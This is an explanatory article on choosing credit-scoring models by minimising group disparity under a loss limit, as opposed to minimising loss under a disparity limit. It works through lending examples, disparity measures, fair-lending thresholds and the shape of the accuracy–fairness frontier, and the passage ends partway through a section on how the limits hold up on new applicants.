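# Minimising disparity within an accuracy limit, as an alternative to fairness-constrained learning

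## What are the two ways of limiting a trade-off between accuracy and fairness?

Fairness-constrained learning and accuracy-constrained optimisation are two methods for choosing a predictive model when the most accurate one available produces different results for different groups of people. In fairness-constrained learning, a decision maker sets the largest acceptable difference between the groups, then looks for the most accurate model within that limit. In accuracy-constrained optimisation, the decision maker sets the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then looks for the model with the smallest difference between the groups. Research on fair machine learning mostly uses the first method, although *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) formulated both. In 2021, Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova argued for the second method, saying that its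 limit is often easier to state.

Lending is a convenient example because lenders already count their bad loans and, in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits.

### Scores, loss and the benchmark

A lender, for example, might have records of past borrowers. Each record holds what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, payment history, the size of the loan), the borrower's group, and whether the borrower later defaulted. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this example with the usual letters, X for the features, A for the group and Y for the outcome. Y = 1 means default and Y = 0 means repayment. A model f turns X into a risk score between 0 and 1, which is the applicant's predicted probability of default. A score of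 0.08 means a predicted 8% chance of default.

A lender turns scores into decisions by approving applicants who score below some cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan imagine a lender for whom a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. That lender gains on average from an applicant with default probability p only if 1 − p is greater than 6p, so the cut-off is one in seven, or about 14%.

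The loss of a model f, written loss(f), is the average penalty for its prediction errors over all applicants, so lower is better. One common penalty is the squared difference between score and outcome. If an applicant with a score of 0.1 repays (outcome 0), the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. If the same applicant defaults (outcome 1), it is 0.9² = 0.81. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) covers logistic loss as well as squared loss, and a lender might prefer a measure closer to its own accounts, such as the share of approved loans that default. A loss figure means little by itself, so the lender compares it with the loss of a benchmark model, usually the one it already uses.

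The conflict between a low loss and a small gap comes largely from differences in default rates. For example, two groups of equal size might have default rates of 20% and 10%, and features so poor that they reveal only an applicant's group. The scores with the lowest squared loss are then 0.20 for one group and 0.10 for the other, and the loss is 0.125. Giving everybody 0.15 closes the gap and raises the loss to 0.1275, an increase of 2%. Halving the gap, with scores of 0.175 and 0.125, raises the loss by 0.5%. The extra loss grows with the square of the shift, so in this example removing the first few points of the gap adds less loss than removing the last few.

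*Classification* reports a similar result for real credit scores, from an analysis by Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. They compared lending rules for scores of the kind that US credit agencies sell. A single cut-off for everyone earned more profit than requiring equal error rates across racial groups, which in turn earned more than requiring equal approval rates. This kind of analysis may overstate how much profit is lost to fairness, though, because the analysts have only summary statistics and can move the cut-offs but not retrain the score.

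Retraining matters because there is seldom just one good model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that practitioners can often build many equally accurate models, only some of which select members of two groups at similar rates. Langlade and Ferry (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, found that among models within 1% of the best training accuracy, some were highly favourable to a protected group and others were significantly unfavourable. Training accuracy is measured on the data used to build the model, so the range could be different for new applicants. Still, a lender that has never looked for a smaller gap in selection rates may well be able to achieve one with very little loss of accuracy.

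### Three measures of disparity

Disparity(f) measures the gap between two groups as a single number, and the lender has to specify which gap to measure. Let group 1 be the protected group, group 0 the comparison group, and E[ ] an average. Three measures are common.

- Statistical parity compares the average scores of the two groups: E[f(X) | A = 1] − E[f(X) | A = 0].
- Balance for the positive class makes the same comparison among people who default: E[f(X) | Y = 1, A = 1] − E[f(X) | Y = 1, A = 0].
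- Balance for the negative class makes it among people who repay: E[f(X) | Y = 0, A = 1] − E[f(X) | Y = 0, A = 0].

A value of zero means that the model satisfies the criterion. In lending, "positive" refers to the bad outcome, a reversal that *Classification* describes as a frequent source of confusion. The two balance conditions come from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). They are based on the idea that two people who go on to behave in the same way should get comparable scores, whichever group they belong to.

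The measures can give different results for the same model. Suppose the default rates are still 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 0, but a better model gives defaulters an average score of 0.40 and repayers 0.10 in both groups. Both balance gaps are then zero, but the average score is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16 in group 1 and 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.13 in group 0. The statistical parity gap is therefore 0.03, only because a larger share of group 1 defaults.

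These scores are also not calibrated within groups. They predict a default rate of 16% for group 1, where the true rate is 20%, and 13% for group 0, where it is 10%. Calibration would require, for example, that about 16% of the people in each group with a score of 0.16 default. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no model can be calibrated within groups and also have both balance gaps at zero, unless the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly. In this example, calibrated scores would have to average 0.20 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 0. If both balance gaps were zero, defaulters would average the same score x in both groups, and repayers the same score y. Then 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1, and the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means predicting every outcome with certainty. Calibration within groups also makes the statistical parity gap equal to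 the difference in default rates, here ten points, so a lender that wants a smaller gap must accept miscalibrated scores for at least one group.

Researchers disagree about which measure suits lending. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) favours separation, on the grounds that equal acceptance rates ignore real differences in default. Separation requires scores to be unrelated to group once the outcome is known, and the two balance measures test for this using averages. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object that satisfying separation does no good where the recorded outcome itself reflects existing injustice.

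A small gap on one measure also doesn't imply small gaps on the others. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for models calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of several kinds of unfairness stays the same if accuracy does. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can therefore only trade one kind of unfairness for another. So "the model with the smallest disparity" always means the one with the smallest disparity on the chosen measure.

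All three measures also compare averages, and groups with equal averages can still receive unequal decisions. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.10, while half of group 1 scores 0 and the other half 0.20. Both groups average 0.10, but a lender that approves scores below 0.14 would approve all of group 0 and only half of group 1. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu avoid this with a stricter form of statistical parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, so that approval rates match at any cut-off.

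### The two problems in symbols

Fairness-constrained learning is the problem

minimise loss(f) subject to |disparity(f)| ≤ c.

The search covers a class of models f, such as all scoring formulas of a certain type. The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. When c = 0, no gap is allowed, and a larger c permits one. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues start with constraints that require exact equality, then replace the zero with a positive number to allow small violations.

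This remains the usual way to pose the question. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) minimises loss with a cap on unfairness, and *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) states that methods that build fairness into training rely on a "user-defined unfairness level". In Fairlearn, a software package for reducing unfairness, the user enters this number as `difference_bound`, which the package's *Reductions* guide sets to 0.01 in its examples. The bound limits how far each group may be from the overall average, so two groups can differ from each other by up to 0.02.

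Accuracy-constrained optimisation swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise |disparity(f)| subject to loss(f) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the loss tolerance. Decision makers often set it relative to the benchmark, as ε = (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark). With δ = 0.05 the new model's loss may be up to 5% higher than the benchmark's; with δ = 0 it may not be higher at all. In the example with two featureless groups, a benchmark loss of 0.125 and a δ of 0.02 give a tolerance of 0.1275, just enough to give everyone the same score. (The notation is a nuisance: *Fair Regression* and Fairlearn both use epsilon for the limit on disparity.)

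The models that meet the loss limit form the set of good models, also called the Rashomon set. The second problem is to pick the model in that set with the smallest gap. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that models drawn at random from such sets were much less fair than the fairest model in them.

### A menu of five models

Suppose a lender has five candidate models and would approve the same number of loans with each. It measures loss by the default rate among approved loans, and disparity by the difference in average risk scores. All the numbers are invented.

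| Model | Default rate among approved loans | Gap in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 12 |
| B | 2.1% | 8 |
| C | 2.3% | 5 |
| D | 2.8% | 3 |
| E | 4.0% | 0 |

Each model in the table has a smaller gap than the one above it but leads to more defaults. The five models form this lender's accuracy–fairness frontier, meaning that nobody can improve on any of them in one column without doing worse in the other. A model with a default rate of 2.4% and a gap of nine points would not be on the frontier, because B has a lower default rate and a smaller gap.

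If the lender uses fairness-constrained learning with a gap limit of 5, models C, D and E qualify, and the lender picks C because it has the fewest defaults of the three. Tightening the limit to 4 rules out C, so the lender picks D. On 10,000 approved loans, that one-point change raises defaults from 230 to 280, which the lender could not have predicted from the limit alone.

With accuracy-constrained optimisation and a default limit of 2.2%, only A and B qualify, and the lender picks B because it has the smaller gap. If A, with a default rate of 2.0%, is the benchmark, this limit corresponds to δ = 0.10, a 10% increase. A limit in percentage points can be much looser than it sounds. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists "within one to two percentage points of the baseline" among the tolerances that financial institutions use for performance metrics such as accuracy. Applied to this default rate,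 one percentage point would raise the limit to 3.0%, which is 50% above the benchmark, and the lender would pick D.

A lender that limits the gap must first decide how many points of difference in average score are acceptable, and then finds out how many more defaults result. If it instead limits defaults, it must first decide how many bad loans it can carry, and then finds out how large a gap remains. The dispute between the two approaches is about which of these limits a decision maker can specify.

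## Why might a tolerable loss be easier to state than a tolerable gap?

A lender may find it easier to state a tolerable loss because it already has experience with defaults. It counts them, sets money aside for them and tightens its rules when they rise, so it has some idea of how many it can bear. It seldom has comparable experience with gaps in average risk scores. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) make this argument briefly in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. They write that it may be unclear how a lender should specify an acceptable difference in scores, but that the lender "can easily specify an acceptable average default rate among approved loans".

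Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Both approaches need a limit from the decision maker, either on disparity or on loss.
2. Lenders already manage to performance targets, so they can say how much performance they can afford to lose.
3. Nothing comparable tells them what gap in risk scores is acceptable.
4. The limit should go on the quantity that the decision maker can judge.
5. So the lender should limit loss and minimise disparity.

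A tolerable loss can be easier to state than a tolerable gap even when unequal treatment matters more than defaults. A lender might think a racial gap far more serious than a few extra bad loans and still put the limit on bad loans, because it can defend a figure for them. The claim is also conditional, since Coston and colleagues recommend their method for decision makers who struggle to specify a disparity limit but know what loss they can tolerate.

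Their passage cites no evidence that lenders are in this position, but Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) provides some. Relman Colfax is a law firm that examined the model of Upstart, an online lending platform, under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. The firm reports that some financial institutions refuse any alternative model that performs too far below the existing one. It gives the example of a 5% fall in KS, credit modellers' measure of how well scores separate defaulters from repayers. A lender can set this limit by looking at how it maintains its models. If its modellers would not rebuild a model whose KS had dropped by 5% on newer data, the lender can hardly call the same drop unacceptable when it comes with a smaller disparity.

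A lender that cannot say what loss is tolerable in the abstract can still require a new model to be no less accurate than its existing one. Coston and colleagues need only the average loss of this existing model, the benchmark, to set the limit. The lender could limit disparity in the same way, but keeping the gap no larger than it is now would do nothing to reduce it. Holding loss at its present level leaves the lender free to look for a model with a smaller gap.

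### What makes a gap in scores hard to judge

A three-point gap in average risk score can affect applicants differently depending on the lender's cut-off. Suppose half of group 0 scores 5% and half 10%, while half of group 1 scores 8% and half 13%. The group averages differ by three points. With a cut-off of 14%, the lender approves everybody. With a cut-off of 12%, it approves all of group 0 and half of group 1, and with a cut-off of 9%, it approves half of each group.

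The cut-off can also move a disparity from approvals into prices. Upstart's partner banks lend only up to a maximum interest rate, and the rate depends on the applicant's predicted risk. As Relman Colfax points out, a bank with a low maximum might reject more applicants and so have a larger gap in approvals. A bank with a high maximum might approve those applicants at higher rates, which narrows the gap in approvals but widens the gap in prices.

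Defaults are easier to convert into profit than a score gap is. Suppose the lender moves from model C to model D in the menu of five models, which adds 50 defaults per 10,000 loans. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan costs 6, profit falls from 9,770 − 1,380 = 8,390 to 9,720 − 1,680 = 8,040, or by about 4%. The lender can then decide whether that loss is acceptable. It has no similar way to value the accompanying fall in the score gap from five points to three.

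Differences in default rates make the gap even harder to interpret. If two groups default at 20% and 10%, calibrated scores have a ten-point gap, so a lender with a three-point gap has already removed most of the difference. If both groups default at 10%, a three-point gap means that the lender's average prediction is wrong for at least one of them. A recession that doubled the rates in the first example to 40% and 20% would also double the calibrated gap to twenty points, even if the lender treated everyone as before. Loss would rise too, but a tolerance set as a percentage above the benchmark's loss on the same data would rise with it.

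The lender would also need a separate limit for each measure of disparity. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide lists six kinds of fairness constraint, including equal selection rates, equal error rates, and equal rates of correct or false alarms. The lender cannot require a gap of zero on every measure, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration and the two balance conditions conflict when default rates differ between groups. It has to decide how large a gap to allow on each measure, and a three-point gap may be trivial on one but not on another.

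Bounded group loss, one of Fairlearn's six constraints, is a partial exception. It requires the average loss in every group to stay below a ceiling that the user chooses. In the guide's example, one group has an average loss of 0.05 and another 0.50, so a ceiling of 0.10 would rule the model out. A lender that can name a tolerable loss for all its applicants can presumably name one for each group, so it doesn't have to judge what score gap is tolerable. But the constraint doesn't control score gaps, since two groups can have the same loss and very different average scores.

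### The disparity limits that already exist

An obvious objection is that people do put numbers on acceptable disparity. The best-known number in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with the other agencies, gives an example. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other groups' rates by the white rate gives 85%, 80% and 75%, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

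The same document calls the 80% line a "rule of thumb" and denies that it tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". A lower ratio only supports an initial inference and gives the agencies a reason to ask for more information. They may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 80%. If an employer rejected everyone with an arrest record, and this excluded 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, the ratio would be 90/96, or about 94%. The agencies would still object, because the employer's policy excludes Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often and the figures come from a large sample. Conversely, an employer that hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women has a ratio of 67%, but the numbers are too small to prove anything.

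Fair-lending tests use similar numbers. In the Upstart review, Relman Colfax used the adverse impact ratio for approvals and the standardised mean difference for interest rates and risk scores. The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, and the firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. The standardised mean difference is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary across all applicants. The firm's threshold for this measure was 0.30. A three-point gap in a lender's scores gives a standardised difference of 0.30 if the standard deviation is ten points, but 0.60 if it is five.

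A conventional limit exists even for gaps in risk scores. Relman Colfax says that many financial institutions use these two thresholds internally, but it treats them as triggers for a search. When its 2021 report found an approval ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, the firm said that this did not by itself demonstrate a violation but did require a search for a less discriminatory model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) added that significant disparities for at least one group are "not unusual" in credit models. A limit that ordinary models often exceed is hard to use as a test of whether a model is acceptable.

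The distinction between triggering a search and certifying a gap is less clear when the ratio is above the threshold. Women also had lower approval rates in the 2021 review, but their ratio was above 0.90, so the firm's method did not call for a search. In practice, that comes close to accepting the gap. The firm justifies the threshold with a hypothetical alternative model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% and lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. Without a threshold, the small decline for women could block the large gain for Black applicants.

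Lenders therefore have some guidance on what gap is acceptable, in the form of conventional numbers that some of them act on. But the reasons for those numbers are mostly about where to direct attention, and they give a lender little help in deciding when to stop reducing the gap. If a lender used a ratio of 0.90 as the limit in fairness-constrained learning, the method would not favour a model with a ratio of 0.97 over one at 0.90, even if the two had almost the same loss. By contrast, the EEOC (2024) hiring regulation directs employers who have several "substantially equally valid" procedures to use the one with the least adverse impact, which amounts to minimising disparity subject to a performance requirement.

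The four-fifths rule may also soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statute's disparate impact provisions would remain, so employers could still face private lawsuits but would have no official rule of thumb for the size of the gap.

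### Default rate and average loss are different numbers

A more serious objection is that Coston and colleagues expect a lender to know the default rate among approved loans, but their method limits the average loss over all applicants, including those the lender rejects. Two models can have the same average loss and very different default rates.

Suppose a lender has 4,000 applicants, 1,000 of each of four types, and approves everyone who scores below 14%. Models F and G score them as follows.

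| Type of applicant | True default rate | Score from F | Score from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 46% | 40% |

Each model is right about two types and wrong by six percentage points about the other two, so their average squared losses are equal, at 0.1275. F's mistakes are harmless because it overstates the risk of types 3 and 4, whom the lender should reject anyway. G confuses types 2 and 3, which lie on either side of the cut-off, so the lender approves type 3 instead of type 2. Both models lead to 2,000 loans, but F's result in 40 + 100 = 140 defaults (7%) and G's in 40 + 160 = 200 (10%). A loss tolerance of 0.1275 would admit both models, and if G had the smaller disparity, the lender would choose it and have 43% more defaults than with F.

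The mismatch can also exclude models the lender would like. If F gave type 4 a score of 80% instead of 46%, the lender would make the same loans, with the same defaults. But the average loss would rise by 31% to 0.1666, so the model would fail any tolerance of a few per cent.

Changing the definition of loss would be an awkward remedy because the default rate is a ratio, and a new model can change both the number of defaults and the number of loans. A lender could fix the number of loans and count only the defaults among them. Each applicant would then add 1 to the loss if approved and later in default, and 0 otherwise, so the penalty would jump at the cut-off. Such a jump doesn't fit Coston and colleagues' method for risk scores, which assumes that the penalty never changes by more than the score does.

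It's simpler to search using average loss, then run each promising model through the lender's actual approval rules and compare the default rates before choosing one. Relman Colfax planned a similar check for Upstart, which would put scores from alternative models through the company's pricing and approval stages. The check is limited by the lender's information about people it rejected in the past, whose repayment it never observed.

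The evidence that lenders limit falls in KS suggests that modelling teams are used to setting tolerances in statistical terms. The person who can state a limit on loss may therefore be the modeller, not the executive who knows what default rate the business can survive, and someone has to translate between them. The mismatch remains even for lenders that limit falls in KS, because KS depends on how a model ranks applicants, while average loss depends on the scores themselves.

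### A loss limit also picks a gap

A lender that limits loss is still making a decision about fairness. If it sets a default limit of 2.2% when choosing among the five models, it accepts model B's eight-point gap, even if it never discussed that figure. It also turns down a three-point reduction in the gap that would have led to 20 more defaults per 10,000 loans.

A limit on the gap also determines the number of defaults, so this objection doesn't favour either approach. But it does show that the advantage of limiting loss depends on not yet having computed the frontier. At that stage the lender has to begin with one number, and it may as well begin with the one it understands. Once the lender can see all five models, it can compare the pairs directly and has less need to fix either limit in advance.

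Some lenders may already consider the size of the fairness gain before deciding how much loss is too much. Relman Colfax notes that a lender might accept a fall in performance beyond its usual threshold "to achieve an exceptionally large benefit to an affected class". A lender that does so is judging how much performance to trade for fairness, a judgement that researchers have also tried to elicit by asking people directly. A lender that says its tolerance simply reflects business need should be able to explain why that need does not change with the size of the gain.

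### Which gap, and between whom?

Coston and colleagues also let the user choose which disparity to minimise. Besides statistical parity and the two balance measures, their method can minimise the average risk score of a disadvantaged group without comparing it to any other group's, which they call an affirmative action measure. A narrower version averages over only the group's members with a given outcome.

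Fairness-constrained learning requires the same choice, so the need to choose is no reason to prefer it. But the choice may have larger consequences when the disparity is minimised. A limit of three points on the statistical parity gap lets the lender stop at three points, while a minimising algorithm continues until the gap reaches zero or the loss reaches the tolerance. The model discussed earlier has a statistical parity gap of 0.03 and balance gaps of zero. Subtracting 0.03 from every score in group 1 closes the statistical parity gap but opens gaps of 0.03 between the two groups' defaulters and between their repayers. The minimisation does not rule out this result if the extra loss is within the tolerance.

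With more than two groups, the lender must also decide whose disparity counts. Relman Colfax describes two alternatives to a model under which Black and Hispanic applicants both have approval ratios of 80%. One raises the ratio to 85% for Black applicants and 82% for Hispanic applicants, and the other does the reverse. The firm suggests comparing the total shortfall, meaning how many more people in the affected groups would get loans at the comparison group's approval rate. If that rate is 50%, and there are 10,000 Black and 20,000 Hispanic applicants, the first alternative reduces the shortfall by 250 + 200 = 450 people and the second by 100 + 500 = 600. This rule is defensible but not neutral, because it favours the alternative that gives the larger increase to the larger group.

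The firm also rejects any alternative that pushes a new group's ratio below 0.90, however much it helps another group. If the ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.91, the firm rejects a model that lowers it below 0.90. The procedure limits the loss in performance and tries to reduce one group's disparity, but it also caps the disparity of every other group, so the lender still needs at least one number for a tolerable gap.

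### When the argument holds, for a lender and for a regulator

The argument is good for a lender that meets three conditions. First, the lender set a performance target before anyone raised fairness, such as how much deterioration would lead it to rebuild its model. Second, it has checked how a given tolerance for average loss affects its default rate at its own cut-off. Third, it has reasons for its choice of disparity measure, because the loss tolerance provides none. A new lender with no benchmark or default history may find a tolerable loss no easier to state than a tolerable gap. If a contract or court order requires an approval ratio of at least 0.90, the tolerable gap is already known and the lender should start from it.

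A regulator doesn't run the business and usually can't say what default rate a particular lender can bear. It can more easily apply one disparity threshold to every lender it supervises, because an adverse impact ratio of 0.90 means the same thing arithmetically at a mortgage bank and at a lender to people with poor credit, even though their tolerable default rates differ. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine. During an examination, the regulator can use the lender's existing performance as the limit. Coston and colleagues describe regulators as asking whether a lender could have made more loans to minority applicants without affecting default rates. Setting δ = 0 lets the regulator ask this without deciding how much extra loss is reasonable.

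The regulator must also have a legal reason to ask. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when supervising lenders. Other laws may still give a regulator reason to ask, including the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

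A regulator that wants to allow some extra loss needs a figure for how much. Relman Colfax reported in 2021 that neither courts nor agencies had set one, and the lack of a figure later mattered in the dispute over Upstart's model. Asking the lender for its tolerance is risky, because a lender that wants to keep its model has an incentive to name a very small amount. The regulator can instead ask how much deterioration the lender has accepted before rebuilding a model, and hold the lender to that amount.

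## Do the two approaches lead to different models?

In principle, the two approaches lead to the same models, because both choose from the same accuracy–fairness frontier. In practice, the choice of limit may matter a lot if a lender fixes it before seeing the frontier. Some limits rule out every model, and some hold better than others on new applicants. The most obvious limits, no gap and no extra loss, lead to opposite ends of the frontier.

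### How a limit on the gap matches a limit on loss

Take again two equal groups whose features reveal only an applicant's group, this time with default rates of 30% and 10%. The most accurate scores are 0.30 and 0.10, with a squared loss of 0.15. The cheapest way to narrow the gap is to move both scores towards 0.20 by the same amount. If d is the gap that remains, each score has moved by (0.20 − d)/2, and the lowest possible loss is

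loss = 0.15 + (0.20 − d)²/4.

| Gap (points) | Lowest loss | Increase over the most accurate model | Extra loss per further point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1500 | 0% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.1506 | 0.4% | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.1525 | 1.7% | 0.00050 |
| 5 | 0.1556 | 3.8% | 0.00075 |
| 0 | 0.1600 | 6.7% | 0.00100 |

A lender that limits the gap to 10 points gets the model in the middle row, with a loss of 0.1525. A lender that limits loss to 0.1525 gets the same model, because any smaller gap would require a higher loss. The same is true of every other row, so each gap limit between 0 and 20 points has a matching loss limit.

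Limits outside this range have no further effect. A gap limit of 25 points changes nothing because the most accurate model already meets it, and a loss limit of 0.17 is more than enough to close the gap.

The frontier in this example is convex, meaning that each further point cut from the gap adds more loss than the last. This is because models can be averaged. A model that gives every applicant the average of their scores from the two models at the ends of the table has a gap exactly halfway between theirs, at 10 points. Its loss is 0.1525, below the halfway figure of 0.155, because squared loss is convex. If the lender's class of models doesn't include such averages, the lender can pick one of the two models at random for each applicant. Loss and gap are then both exactly halfway, so the frontier can be a straight line between two models but can never rise above it.

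Menon and Williamson (2017) proved in *The cost of fairness in classification* that the frontier is convex for classifiers when both performance and fairness are weighted averages of error rates. They warn that the proof doesn't cover the adverse impact ratio.

The last column of the table gives the rate at which loss trades off against disparity. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, and it can serve as a penalty weight in place of the limit. At a gap of 10 points it is 0.05 units of loss per unit of gap, so a lender that minimised loss + 0.05 × gap would arrive at the same model without a limit. In accuracy-constrained optimisation the multiplier applies to loss instead, so its value is the reciprocal, 20 units of gap per unit of loss.

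### The best decision rules along the frontier

For approvals and rejections, as opposed to scores, researchers have worked out what the models on the frontier look like. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, assume that the true default probabilities are known. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections count equally, the most accurate rule rejects everyone whose probability of default is above 50%. Suppose this rule rejects a larger share of group 1. The most accurate rules with a smaller gap in rejection rates then use a different cut-off for each group:

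- group 1: 1/2 + t/(2p₁)
- group 0: 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of all applicants. At t = 0 both cut-offs are 50%, and raising t narrows the gap between the groups until it closes. Zeng and colleagues proved that varying t alone is enough to cover the whole frontier.

If group 1 makes up a quarter of applicants and t is 0.05, its cut-off is 60% and group 0's is about 46.7%. At these cut-offs, narrowing the gap by another percentage point adds the same number of errors in either group. To do it in group 1, the lender approves another 1% of the group, or 0.25% of all applicants. These people have a 60% chance of default, so approving them instead of rejecting them adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 errors per person, which raises the overall error rate by 0.05 percentage points. To do it in group 0, the lender has to reject another 0.75% of all applicants, but each rejection at a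 default probability of 46.7% adds only about 0.067 errors, so the overall increase is the same. The parameter t is therefore the increase in the error rate, in points, for each further point by which the gap narrows. If this increase were smaller in one group, the lender could reduce errors without changing the gap by shifting some of the adjustment to that group.

Two papers from 2026 build on this result. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues prove that every classifier on the frontier minimises error plus some multiple of disparity. They use this to estimate the frontier from default probabilities and group membership alone. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* uses the same one-parameter family to let a user choose the trade-off after training.

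*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) covers a wider range of payoffs and fairness measures. Its theorem applies to both problems, because it implies that there is a best attainable payoff for each level of fairness and a best attainable fairness for each payoff. But a lender could not always defend the optimal rule. Under some measures that count how much a decision helps or harms the applicant, the best rule for a group approves the people least likely to repay. For gaps in approval rates, Wilms and Heitz found only ordinary cut-offs.

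Separate cut-offs for each group may also be illegal. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model without access to group membership still comes close to using separate cut-offs, because group membership can be inferred from other features. If those features are less informative about group membership, the lender has fewer rules to choose from and its frontier is worse, but a limit on accuracy and a limit on disparity still lead to the same frontier.

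### A model that no exchange rate selects

Exchange rates don't work for every frontier. Suppose the menu of five models had a sixth, F, with a default rate of 2.5% and a gap of 4.8 points. (This F is unrelated to the one in the example with four types of applicant.) F falls between C (2.3% and 5 points) and D (2.8% and 3 points). Neither C nor D is better than F on both counts, so F is on the frontier. A lender with a gap limit of 4.9 points would choose F, and so would a lender with a default limit of 2.6%.

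A lender that minimises a weighted sum, default rate + w × gap, will never choose F. F has a lower sum than C only if 0.2w > 0.2, so w must be above 1. It has a lower sum than D only if 1.8w < 0.3, so w must be below 1/6. No weight meets both conditions.

Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods that build fairness into training minimise a weighted sum of this kind, and so miss models wherever the frontier is not convex, as may well happen with neural networks. They recommend Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far a model falls short of the best attainable value on each measure, weights the two shortfalls, and minimises the larger one. In the menu, the best values are a default rate of 2.0% and a gap of zero. If the lender multiplies only the default shortfall, by 9.6, both of F's weighted shortfalls are 4.8. The larger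 weighted shortfall is 5 for C, 7.7 for D and at least 8 for the rest, so the lender chooses F. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a related method for the same reason, to find policies that trade off two kinds of fairness.

It's less clear that a lender should want F. If it scores a random 60% of applicants with C and the other 40% with D, the default rate is 0.6 × 2.3 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 2.5%, the same as F's, but the gap is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 points instead of 4.8. F is therefore no longer on the frontier once the lender allows mixing. Coston and colleagues' algorithm searches over random mixtures and then reduces the result to at most two models.

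Mixing can give two identical applicants different scores by chance. It can also hide each model's gap. If a lender alternates between a model with a five-point gap against one group and a model with a five-point gap against the other, the average gap is zero, but every applicant faces a model with a five-point gap. For scores, the lender can often avoid choosing at random by averaging the two models, which gives the same gap as mixing and, with squared loss, no higher loss. Averaging could still raise or lower the default rate, so the lender would have to check it. If the lender can neither mix nor average, F remains a reasonable choice, and the lender will find it with a limit but not with a weighted sum.

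### Whether any model qualifies

A fairness-constrained problem nearly always has a solution, because a model that gives everyone the same score has no gap on any of the three measures and so meets every gap limit. Menon and Williamson similarly note that a completely random classifier is maximally fair. But a model that gives everyone the same score can be useless. In the example with two featureless groups, it has a loss of 0.16, so a lender with a loss limit of 0.155 would reject it. If every model with a lower loss exceeds the gap limit, fairness-constrained learning will still produce this one, and the lender has to notice for itself that the loss is too high.

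With accuracy-constrained optimisation, the benchmark always meets the loss limit set from its own performance. The lender therefore has at least one candidate and can't end up with a larger gap than the benchmark's on the data used for the search. This holds only if the benchmark belongs to the class of models that the lender searches. If the benchmark is a large neural network and the lender wants a short scoring formula, there may be no formula that is accurate enough. There may also be no candidate when the limit isn't based on the benchmark. A default target of 1.9%, for example, would rule out every model on the menu. In such cases the algorithm of Coston and colleagues returns no model, which alerts the lender to the conflict.

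### Which number holds up on new applicants

A lender sets its limit using past data and then applies the model to new applicants. The quantity it limits tends to stay close to that limit, while the other quantity depends on the data. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) tested a fairness-constrained method on Adult, a standard census dataset, repeating each test 1,000 times.

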